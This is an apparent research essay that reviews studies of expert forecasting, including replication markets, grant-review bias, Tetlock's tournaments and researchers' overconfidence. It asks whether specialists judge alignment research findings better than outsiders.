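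How completely the first five replications failed is debatable. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, called the results "mixed". Two of the replications fell short of significance but supported the original effect when analysts pooled the old and new data, and commentators judged two to be uninterpretable. The experts may have been right about the biology but underestimated how hard it would be for another laboratory to repeat the work. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that the project completed only 50 of 193 planned experiments, and that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193.

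Yet the experts had seen the replication plans, and they still gave their second and third highest forecasts of significance to the two replications whose methods later drew the most criticism. Alignment researchers would have fewer problems with replication methods when code and model weights are public, because another group can then rerun the experiment almost exactly. They should therefore forecast simple repetitions better than the cancer researchers did. There is no similar reason to expect better forecasts of whether a finding holds for new models or under stronger attacks.

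### Topic expertise and new experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested topic expertise on a set of experiments with more varied results. Nearly 10,000 people did a simple online task under one of 18 conditions, such as higher pay, delayed pay or a donation to charity. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts, mostly economists and some psychologists, the results for three conditions and asked them to forecast average effort in the other 15.

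DellaVigna and Pope recorded whether each expert had written a paper on the topic of each condition. An economist who had written about people's preference for immediate rewards, for example, counted as a specialist on delayed pay but not on charitable giving. They could then compare each expert's errors on and off their own topics, adjusting for how hard each condition was to predict. Having written on a topic made no detectable difference to accuracy. Errors were, if anything, slightly larger on experts' own topics, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the average error.

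This result is better evidence than the cancer study that working on a topic doesn't necessarily improve forecasts about it, because the outcomes varied and each expert served as their own comparison. But it doesn't show that specialists are overconfident. Overestimates and underestimates counted the same, so we can't tell from the result whether experts favoured the incentives they had studied.

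Other kinds of expertise did not improve accuracy either. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students were at least as accurate as the experts. Behavioural economists did no better than other economists, and having run studies with the same online workforce made no difference. The least-cited third of the experts was the most accurate, the reverse of what Benjamin and colleagues found with the h-index. This reversal makes it more likely that the eminent cancer researchers did well because they were pessimistic about a set of experiments that all happened to fail.

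The experts expected none of this. When DellaVigna and Pope asked them who would forecast best, they predicted that highly cited researchers would beat less cited ones and that PhD students would do worse. A regulator who picks an adviser by reputation is probably relying on the same mistaken belief.

Averaging forecasts made them much more accurate. The typical expert's forecasts were off by about 8% of average effort, but the mean forecast of all 208 experts was off by 5% and beat 96% of the individual experts. Averaging just five experts provided most of the benefit, cutting the error from 169 points to 114, compared with 93 for the whole group.

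But averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a meta-analysis of 104 papers, gives the example of economists who predicted how many people would return a lost wallet. On average, they expected 69% to return an empty wallet, 69% to return one with $13 and 66% to return one with $94. The actual figures were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists missed the main result, that people are more likely to return wallets that contain more money, and polling more economists would not have fixed that. A panel of interpretability researchers who had all learned from the same papers could also share an error that averaging would not remove.

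The Social Science Prediction Platform covers a much wider range of studies. Researchers post upcoming projects there and invite people to forecast the results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a project's field again did not increase accuracy. Forecasters as a whole overestimated how well treatments would work, although their average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. The paper's abstract does not report whether field experts were more optimistic than other academics, the comparison most relevant here.

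More confident forecasters were also less accurate. In posts announcing the paper, Vivalt (2025) notes that this differs from most earlier work and attributes it to overconfident forecasters, whom the platform can follow from one survey to the next. If that's right, confidence may reflect the forecaster more than the study. In the earlier experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, by contrast, the PhD students, MBA students and online workers who expected to get more answers right tended to be more accurate. With results this mixed, it would be risky to trust a specialist over an outsider just because the specialist is more confident.

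DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to improve the forecasts by shrinking them and by giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. The shrinking is much like Smith and Winkler's correction for estimates that look too good. Both methods require a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which alignment researchers would first have to build.

In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters remained unrealistically optimistic about a treatment even after learning that a pilot had found no effect. Those who considered themselves more expert in the subject seemed especially resistant to new information. A true specialist may have good reasons to discount a pilot, but the experiments on overclaiming showed that people's ratings of their own expertise are a poor measure of what they know.

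The economists' results may not apply to alignment. Everyone has some experience of how people respond to pay, praise or a deadline, so an economist who has never studied charitable giving can still make a sensible guess about it. Few people have comparable intuitions about what happens when someone adds a vector to a model's activations. Specialist knowledge could therefore help more in alignment than in social science, at least when forecasting the details of an experiment.

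### Students and laypeople

The cancer study also included 58 trainees, who were graduate students and postdocs and so novices only in a loose sense. On significance, the experts were less optimistic than the trainees and scored better, with a mean Brier score of 0.43 against 0.51. On effect size, the mean scores were equal, and the median trainee did better than the median expert. Yet the experts were more optimistic within their specialty than outside it. This could happen if general experience makes researchers more sceptical and work on a particular topic makes them less so. If Benjamin and colleagues had compared the experts only with trainees, they might have concluded that expertise reduces overoptimism.

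*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 beginners, who were undergraduates at an American university, with 98 more experienced participants, mainly doctoral students and early-career researchers. The experienced group knew far more about statistics and research methods, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the preprints, which ranged from humour in the Italian lockdown to the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexicans. Participants estimated each claim's chance of replicating, discussed it in a group and then revised their estimates. Other researchers carried out 29 replications with adequate statistical power, and 19 succeeded.

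After discussion, the beginners put 69% of claims on the correct side of 50% and the experienced participants 61%, but this doesn't show that experience made people worse at forecasting. The two groups scored almost the same on the other accuracy measure, the average distance between forecast and outcome, with no significant difference. The gap in correct classifications was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but not when Marcoci and colleagues kept only the 24 replications that met a stricter standard of statistical power (p = 0.064). When they pooled the estimates within each discussion group, the share of correct classifications was 66% for beginners and 64% for experienced participants.

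None of these numbers is impressive, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated and someone who always said "yes" would have been right 66% of the time. The participants judged the overall rate well. The experienced group expected 65% of claims to replicate and the beginners expected 69%, so neither group was nearly as overoptimistic as the cancer researchers. But they were poor at telling which claims would replicate. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.25 for the experienced group and 0.18 for the beginners, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

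The beginners also became more certain after discussion and gave narrower ranges, while the experienced participants' ranges stayed about as wide as before. This added certainty had some justification, because the beginners' estimates tended to move in the right direction on the 29 replicated claims. But the beginners ended up more certain than the experienced group without being clearly more accurate.

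Laypeople can do about as well as this with very little information. In a study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, which Marcoci and colleagues summarise, 233 people judged whether 27 social science findings would replicate. The participants were first-year psychology students and people recruited through social media or an online marketplace for small jobs. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw how strong the original statistical evidence was, with an explanation of how to read it, were right 67% of the time. They needed no knowledge of the subject to use the extra information. An outsider judging an alignment paper might similarly benefit from knowing how many models the researchers tested and how large the improvement over a simple baseline was.

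Experts sometimes forecast much better than laypeople. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to forecast the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists about average outcomes and the effects of the treatments. Giving households well-calibrated reference numbers, or paying them to make an effort, improved their accuracy about as much as a university education.

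Novices' errors can also be easy to correct. The undergraduates, MBA students and online workers whom DellaVigna and Pope surveyed made larger errors than the experts in predicting how much effort people would make, but they ranked the 15 conditions just as well. The online workers in particular expected too little effort across the conditions. The ranking based on their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average. Their underestimation resembles poor calibration in probability forecasts, and a few reference results could have corrected much of it.

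The German study does not show whether the economists would also have beaten political scientists or education researchers. A regulator would need that kind of comparison when deciding whether an interpretability researcher or an RLHF researcher should assess a steering result.

### Replication markets

A replication market lets people bet on whether findings will replicate. A contract might pay $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 60 cents, a trader who thinks the chance of replication is 80% will buy, which pushes the price up, and a trader who thinks it is 40% will sell, which pushes it down. The final price serves as the group's probability. People who feel sure can bet more, so they have more influence on the price, but this improves the forecast only if they also know more.

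Across four sets of replications in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 103 findings, Marcoci and colleagues report that prediction markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate for 73% of findings, counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.58. Surveys do nearly as well as markets in a meta-analysis by Evans and colleagues, where the correlation with replication outcomes was 0.47 for average survey forecasts and 0.54 for markets. A market was more accurate than a survey of the same replications in psychology, but in economics the survey was more accurate than the market.

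The markets offer some evidence about generalists, although they were not designed to compare them with specialists. The traders in the psychology market were active researchers in psychology, from graduate students to professors, and they bet on findings from across the discipline. Hardly anyone can have been a specialist on more than a few of these findings. The markets' success therefore came mostly from researchers in neighbouring areas, who as a group could tell strong findings from weak ones fairly well.

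A simple rule may predict replications as well as a market does. For the 29 COVID-19 replications, another team ran a market that started each claim at a price based only on the original p-value, a standard measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Those starting prices were on the right side of 50% for 76% of claims, compared with 69% for the prices after trading and 72% for a survey average. The difference between 76% and 69% is only two claims, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them. This fits the evidence Kahneman and Klein cite that mechanical prediction often matches professional judgement.

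Markets have done worst at predicting whether a finding would extend to new circumstances. An American defence research programme tested 22 hypotheses that applied established social science theories in new settings, and both the market and the survey were right only half the time. With 22 tests, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so this is weak evidence that such forecasts are worthless. Still, it suggests that the 73% for direct replications overstates how well people would judge most safety claims in alignment, because developers usually want to know whether a method will work on a model that did not exist when the researchers tested it.

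## How researchers judge their own work and their own field

Most of the forecasters in these studies were judging other people's experiments, but specialists who assess alignment findings are often judging their own work too. An interpretability researcher who has published on steering vectors might overrate their own paper, steering vectors as an approach, or interpretability as a whole. They can have one of these biases without the others. For example, they might be proud of their paper but think most interpretability research is poor.

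Attachment to an approach or a field bears directly on whether specialists overrate findings in their subfield, since other people produced most of those findings. Attachment to one's own study matters less, because a funder can avoid asking authors to assess their own papers. But it is the easiest of the three kinds of attachment to measure, because researchers can forecast what will happen to their own study and later check the forecast.

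### Their own studies

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) emailed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials and asked how likely their trial was to find a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, to recruit as many patients as planned, and to finish on time. Of these, 740 (16.7%) replied, and 104 of their trials had a result on the main outcome by the time of the analysis.

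| | Significant benefit | Full recruitment | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| How often it happened | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Miscalibration | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The discrimination figures are derived from the other three parts of the score, with small rounding errors. The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, especially completion dates. Their forecasts of the scientific result were somewhat informative. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, there was a 76% chance that the successful trial's leader had given the higher forecast. But miscalibration worsened their score by about as much as this information improved it, so they did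 no better than someone who always said 50%. Perfect recalibration would have lowered their score to about 0.19. It would have helped far more for completion dates, lowering the score from 0.52 to about 0.11. But someone who gave every trial the same 13% chance of finishing on time would have done about as well, because the investigators' forecasts hardly distinguished the trials that finished on time from those that didn't.

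Some investigators were too confident. More than a fifth gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a significant benefit. A trial with 80% statistical power will reach significance 80% of the time if the treatment works as well as its designers assumed, so even someone certain that the treatment works should rarely go above 80%. Benjamin and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy, and they acknowledge that some investigators may have stated more confidence than they felt. They also suspect that trials with good results reported sooner, which would make the investigators' forecasts for these 104 trials look more realistic than their forecasts were overall.

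No outsiders forecast the same trials, so the study can't show whether leading a trial makes people more optimistic about it. Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study of neurology trials that made a similar comparison and did not find co-investigators more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. If that is typical, much of the optimism is shared across the field, and funders won't avoid it by asking experts who aren't running the trial.

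Machine learning researchers are also very optimistic about their own papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years, then asked for the probability that theirs would be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. About half the answers were 75% or higher, and more than 5% were 100%. Forecasts of up to 35% were fairly well calibrated, but above that level, papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to be accepted.

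Only 27% of the possible responses came in, but the respondents' papers did about as well as everyone else's, so the survey did not simply attract people with weak papers. Authors invited to review for the conference were better calibrated than other authors, perhaps because reviewers see how many decent papers fail. Even so, the invited reviewers had a mean Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), and the more senior people invited to oversee them scored 0.33. Answering 25.8% every time would have scored about 0.19.

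Acceptance is a poor proxy for truth, however. The organisers sent 10% of the papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If a paper has probability *p* of acceptance, two independent committees will disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a forecaster who knows *p* will have an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is half as large. A forecaster who knew every paper's chances would therefore still score about 0.115. The authors scored far worse, so luck explains only part of their error. The committees' disagreement also means that many rejections are weak evidence about the paper.

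When two co-authors each ranked the same pair of joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions. Reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, so they may reject a correct paper as too small an advance or accept a defence against jailbreaks that fails a month later. The survey is strong evidence that machine learning researchers overestimate how well other people will receive their work, but much weaker evidence that they overestimate how often their findings hold up.

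### Their own field

Researchers also tend to think well of their field, though less so than of themselves. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, invited every researcher and PhD student at Sweden's state-funded universities to take a survey, and 11,050 (33%) responded. The survey listed eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and openly accounting for methods and results. Respondents compared themselves with others in their field, and their field with other fields, on a seven-point scale.

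| How well they follow good practice | Better | The same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, compared with others in the field | 44% | 55% | under 1% |
| One's field, compared with other fields | 29% | 63% | 8% |

Some fields may be more careful than others, so a respondent who rates their own field highly could be right. But Lindkvist and colleagues also looked at 38 narrower fields separately, and in every one the average respondent rated the field above others, which can't be correct for all of them. The size of the effect varied widely, and in 16 of the 38 fields it was not clearly different from zero, so a general tendency to favour one's own field doesn't mean every field has it.

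How careful researchers thought they were compared with their colleagues was only weakly correlated (0.14) with how good they thought their field was compared with others. This is a good reason not to treat the clinical trial and NeurIPS results as evidence about fields. An interpretability researcher may be far too hopeful about their own next paper but realistic about everyone else's.

The Swedish survey asked about conduct rather than results, and people can admire their colleagues' honesty without believing their findings. Researchers can also see serious faults in a field they like. In *Transparency in conducting and reporting research*, a survey of authors, reviewers and editors across disciplines, 38% of respondents said that undeserved authorship was prevalent in their field, and only 6% said the same of publishing null or negative results. Someone who knows that failed experiments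 rarely get published has a reason to discount the published successes, so favouring one's own field in such a survey doesn't necessarily lead to overconfident forecasts.

Researchers' ratings of their own work can rarely be checked against the facts, but *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of scientists who experiment on animals, allows a partial check. In the survey, 44% said their latest publication reported randomisation, whereas systematic reviews generally find it in about 27% of published papers. For calculating the sample size in advance, the figures were 18% in the survey and 0.5% in the reviews. The scientists may have remembered their papers too favourably, or more careful scientists may have been more likely to answer. Alignment researchers' claims about their habits would be easier to check, since anyone can read a paper to see whether it compares the method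 with plain prompting.

In AI safety itself, the survey by O'Brien and colleagues can't show whether experts favour their own areas, partly because it probably collected few scores from people outside each area. A more informative survey would record each person's subfield and have everyone rate all the areas, so that readers could compare how interpretability and RLHF researchers rate each other's work and their own. Respondents would also rate how promising an area is separately from how reliable its published findings are, because favouritism might affect only the first rating.

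### Their own approach

Researchers within a field often disagree about how to study it. Some interpretability researchers look for circuits and others work with steering vectors, and each group may think the other is wasting its time. An interpretability researcher could therefore overrate findings from one approach and underrate those from another, and the two errors could cancel out in an average over the whole subfield. Evidence on this comes mainly from grant review, where funders ask researchers to score proposals, some very close to their own work and some further from it.

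Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the committees that review grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. A 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the method, which uses nearly 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Li then compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have similar qualifications to temporary members but more influence. Comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would have confused favouritism with quality, because good scientists attract more citations.

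To measure the quality of an application, Li counted citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic soon after the review. This was possible even for rejected applications, because applicants to the NIH have often nearly finished the research they propose. Li could use this measure to distinguish bias from expertise. Bias in favour of related work should raise an applicant's chances regardless of the application's quality, while expertise should help good applications and hurt bad ones, because a reviewer who knows the area can tell them apart.

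Li found both bias and expertise. In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. But committees with related members were also better at identifying applications that went on to earn many citations. In the published article, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

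These reviewers resemble a specialist who forecasts too high on average but ranks the findings well. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, especially for this question. If a whole research community overrates a line of work, its members will both fund and cite it, and their shared mistake will look like good judgement.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers gave lower scores to grant proposals closer to their own expertise. They ran a grant competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school and recruited 142 of its researchers to score 150 proposals. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without seeing the applicants' names or talking to other reviewers. They measured how far each proposal was from each reviewer's expertise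 by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the reviewer's publications.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant pairs of reviewer and proposal. That is large, because scores for a typical proposal had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after adjusting for proposal quality and reviewer generosity. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the quality of the proposals is unlikely to explain the difference.

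Boudreau and colleagues prefer the explanation that experts notice more problems. Anyone can see why a cure for a disease would be valuable, but only someone who knows the method can see why the proposed experiment won't work. Experts might also mark down their competitors, but then the harshest scores should have gone to proposals that were extremely close to the reviewer's work, or both close and highly novel. Neither pattern appeared. This makes rivalry less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a reviewer may see a fairly distant project as competition for the same money.

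Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which combined keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Close and distant reviewers penalized novelty about equally, so there is no sign that specialists were especially hostile to new ideas in their own area, even though they have an established approach to defend there. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so the novel ones may also have been worse.

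### Why close reviewers were generous at the NIH and harsh in the experiment

A reviewer can see more flaws in a familiar kind of project and also like it more, so whether the score is higher or lower depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a specialist takes a full point off a proposal for problems an outsider would miss, but adds half a point out of sympathy for the approach. The specialist will then score the proposal half a point lower than the outsider would. If there are hardly any such problems, the specialist will score it higher.

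The two settings differed in ways that would affect both parts of this sum. The proposals in the experiment were about six pages long and described early ideas, mostly from fairly junior researchers, so they probably had many flaws that only an expert would spot. NIH applicants had usually done much of the work already. NIH reviewers also knew who the applicants were and argued about them in committee, where a sympathetic member could win over the others. Li counted reviewers as related if they had cited the applicant. This tends to pick out people who think well of the applicant, as the search for specialists may have done in the cancer study, whereas keywords also pick out rivals and critics.

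A third study helps narrow down these explanations a little. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, analysed 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. They measured expertise by how similar the text of a proposal was to the reviewer's publications, and counted the closest quarter of reviews as expert. Reviewers submitted their scores before any committee discussion. On a scale from 1 (the best fifth of scores) to 5 (the worst fifth), the experts were slightly more generous, with an average of 2.85 against 3.01 for the others. So specialists can be more generous even without a committee discussion, and also when researchers measure closeness by topic instead of by citation.

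Knowing the applicants' names is therefore a likely reason for the difference. The foundation's reviewers had to consider the applicant's qualifications, so they knew whose work they were judging, unlike the reviewers in the experiment. But the foundation did not assign proposals at random, so its experts may have received better ones. Many alignment specialists know one another and can recognise a colleague's project even without a name on it, so the NIH and the foundation are probably closer comparisons than the anonymous experiment.

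Franzoni and colleagues also followed the funded projects for at least five years. Projects that experts scored one fifth worse had 63% fewer citations and 20% fewer publications. The other reviewers' scores did not significantly predict either outcome. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores did not predict success any better, which is another reason not to choose an adviser by reputation.

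The experts were better at predicting failure than success. Proposals they scored poorly usually turned out badly if the foundation funded them anyway, but many of the proposals they scored highly did much worse than predicted. Some of that is unavoidable, because a top score can only be wrong by being too high. Still, the experts made larger errors on average than the other reviewers, even though their scores were more informative. A funder could reasonably take a specialist's criticism of a steering method more seriously than their praise.

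These results are correlations, and outcomes exist only for funded projects. Franzoni and colleagues corrected statistically for the missing outcomes, but their method assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which projects get funded and not how well they turn out. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, the registration for a newer experiment, describes a stronger design that randomly assigns proposals to reviewers and measures the reviewers' prediction errors. This design could show whether expertise itself causes the errors.

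### Ratings and actual errors

If specialists rate a piece of work higher or lower than outsiders do, at least one group must be wrong about its quality, but the ratings alone can't show which. The harsh reviewers in the endocrine experiment, for example, may have spotted real flaws or exaggerated trivial ones. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 randomised experiments on peer review and concludes that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. But the experiments don't measure the true quality of the research, so they can't establish in general whose evaluations are right.

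In a 1998 experiment that Boudreau describes, editors at the medical journal *BMJ* took a paper they had already accepted, inserted eight errors with its authors' permission, and sent it to several hundred reviewers. The roughly 221 reports they received mentioned about two of the eight errors on average. Some reviewers may have noticed errors without mentioning them, but the result suggests that a favourable review is weak evidence that a paper has no serious mistakes. The experiment varied whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, but it did not vary reviewers' expertise.

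Some evidence suggests that outsiders with the right skills catch things specialists miss. In a 2007 trial at a Spanish medical journal, also described by Boudreau, editors added a statistician to the usual clinical reviewers for randomly chosen manuscripts. Papers reviewed with a statistician improved by 9.1 points on a scale of reporting quality between submission and revision, compared with 4.5 points under ordinary review. Because the statistician was an extra reviewer, some of the benefit may have come from having another reader. Ten of the 36 items on the scale improved significantly, including several on methods and statistics, where a statistician's knowledge should help.

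Alignment researchers could combine these designs cheaply. They could take a steering paper that other groups have replicated, create a second version with a hidden flaw, such as an untuned baseline, and randomly assign one version to each participant. The participants would be interpretability researchers, RLHF researchers and experienced forecasters, and each would estimate the probability that the main result holds up. If specialists give high probabilities to both versions, they are relying more on their trust in the field than on the paper itself. If they give a much lower probability to the flawed version and outsiders don't, their knowledge is helping them detect the flaw, as a funder would hope.

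## Forecasting tournaments: field experts against generalist forecasters

Forecasting tournaments score everyone against the same outcomes, so they can show who was right, which grant proposal scores rarely do. Some tournaments compare specialists with strong outsiders, such as superforecasters or experts from other fields, and not just with students. Their drawback is that participants forecast elections, nuclear tests, hydrogen prices and benchmark scores, and almost never whether a research finding will hold up.

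### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study of this kind is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, according to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately.

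The experts forecast events both inside and outside their specialties, so the outsiders were experts in other fields. Specialists were not significantly more reliable than these outsiders about the region they studied, according to Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, a 2005 review for *The New Yorker*. But they do seem to have been more biased. Forecasters in general overestimated the chance of change, and specialists did so more than outsiders, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes Tetlock's conclusion that, beyond a minimum, knowledge of a subject "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence". No other tournament offers such direct support for the idea that specialists are more overconfident than competent outsiders.

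The experts did only slightly better than a "chimp" who gives all three outcomes an equal chance, and many readers of the book took the harsher message that experts know nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), objected that Tetlock had helped the chimp by dividing the possible answers into reasonable categories. In Collins's example, nobody could predict economic growth of a million per cent. Caplan also pointed out that the only laypeople in the study, Berkeley undergraduates, did far worse than the experts and even worse than the chimp.

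Specialists and outsiders may also tie because the questions are too hard for both. If nobody can foresee an election several years ahead, knowing more about the country won't help. A tie on such questions doesn't show that specialist knowledge would be useless on easier ones.

### Specialisation or thinking style

Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better at calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), hedgehogs did worse even than outsiders who merely paid attention.

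Foxes, by contrast, made better predictions the more they knew about a subject, according to *Finding the Foxes*, a thesis from Leiden University. So specialisation apparently helped foxes and hurt hedgehogs, which may be why it made no difference on average. Thinking style explains more than specialisation does, but hedgehogs who specialised did worst. Because nobody can assign thinking styles at random, something else that hedgehogs have in common could still explain part of the gap between them and foxes. Extreme views alone probably don't explain it, because LeCompte reports that extremism slightly helped foxes.

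Hedgehogs also learned much more from successful forecasts than from failed ones. They changed their minds by 80% as much as Bayes' rule required after a success, but by only 19% as much after a failure. The figures for foxes were 60% and 59%. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for five points more confidence in a theory after each success and five points less after each failure. After five successes and five failures, a fox is almost exactly as confident as before, while a hedgehog is about 15 points more confident, even though the evidence cancels out. An interpretability researcher who counts every successful steering experiment as support for a theory, and blames every failure on a bug, would grow more confident in the same way.

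A group of hedgehogs can still be useful. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average forecast, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. Tetlock's hedgehogs came from many ideologies, so their extreme errors were in different directions. A panel of alignment specialists would get the same benefit only if its members were committed to different theories.

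Open-mindedness can also make forecasts less accurate. When Tetlock asked some experts about the chance that Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios about elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average and 209% among foxes. According to LeCompte, imagining scenarios raised probabilities more for specialists than for outsiders. A specialist who lists every way a defence could fail may therefore become too pessimistic about it.

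### Nuclear weapons and national borders

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, from Pakistan to Sweden, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons. Nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists on borders.

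| | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Discrimination | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |

Tetlock and colleagues had expected the nuclear specialists to exaggerate the risk of nuclear proliferation, because proliferation makes their work look important. Specialists and other forecasters both overestimated the risk, but the specialists did so less. The specialists were also much better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In forecasts of border changes, specialists and others were about equally accurate, and both expected slightly too little change.

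The nuclear result goes against the general pattern in the 2005 book, possibly because a bomb programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can interpret, whereas a border can change through a sudden war. But the evidence for the specialists' advantage is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so a few correct forecasts could account for much of it.

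The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. As with the failed mouse replications, the outcomes all went the same way, so the scores can't distinguish knowledge from general optimism or pessimism.

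### Social scientists on social change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, reports a larger tournament that tested social scientists on their own subject. The organisers gave teams of researchers historical data on trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts over the next year. The first round had 86 teams and the second had 120.

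On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the historical average. They also did not beat the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. This comparison is a bit unfair to the scientists, because combining 802 forecasts cancels many individual errors.

Grossmann and colleagues found that teams with scientific expertise in the domain did better than teams without it. Teams that had published on the topic tended to make smaller errors, but teams that rated their own expertise highly did not. This fits the experiments on overclaiming, in which feeling like an expert and being one had different effects. DellaVigna and Pope, however, found no benefit from having written about a topic. The tasks may explain the difference, because a researcher who has worked with a time series for years knows how much it usually moves, whereas DellaVigna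 and Pope asked about new experiments. Grossmann and colleagues compared the size of errors, so their result can't show which teams were overconfident.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The experts included 32 in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological risks and nine in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

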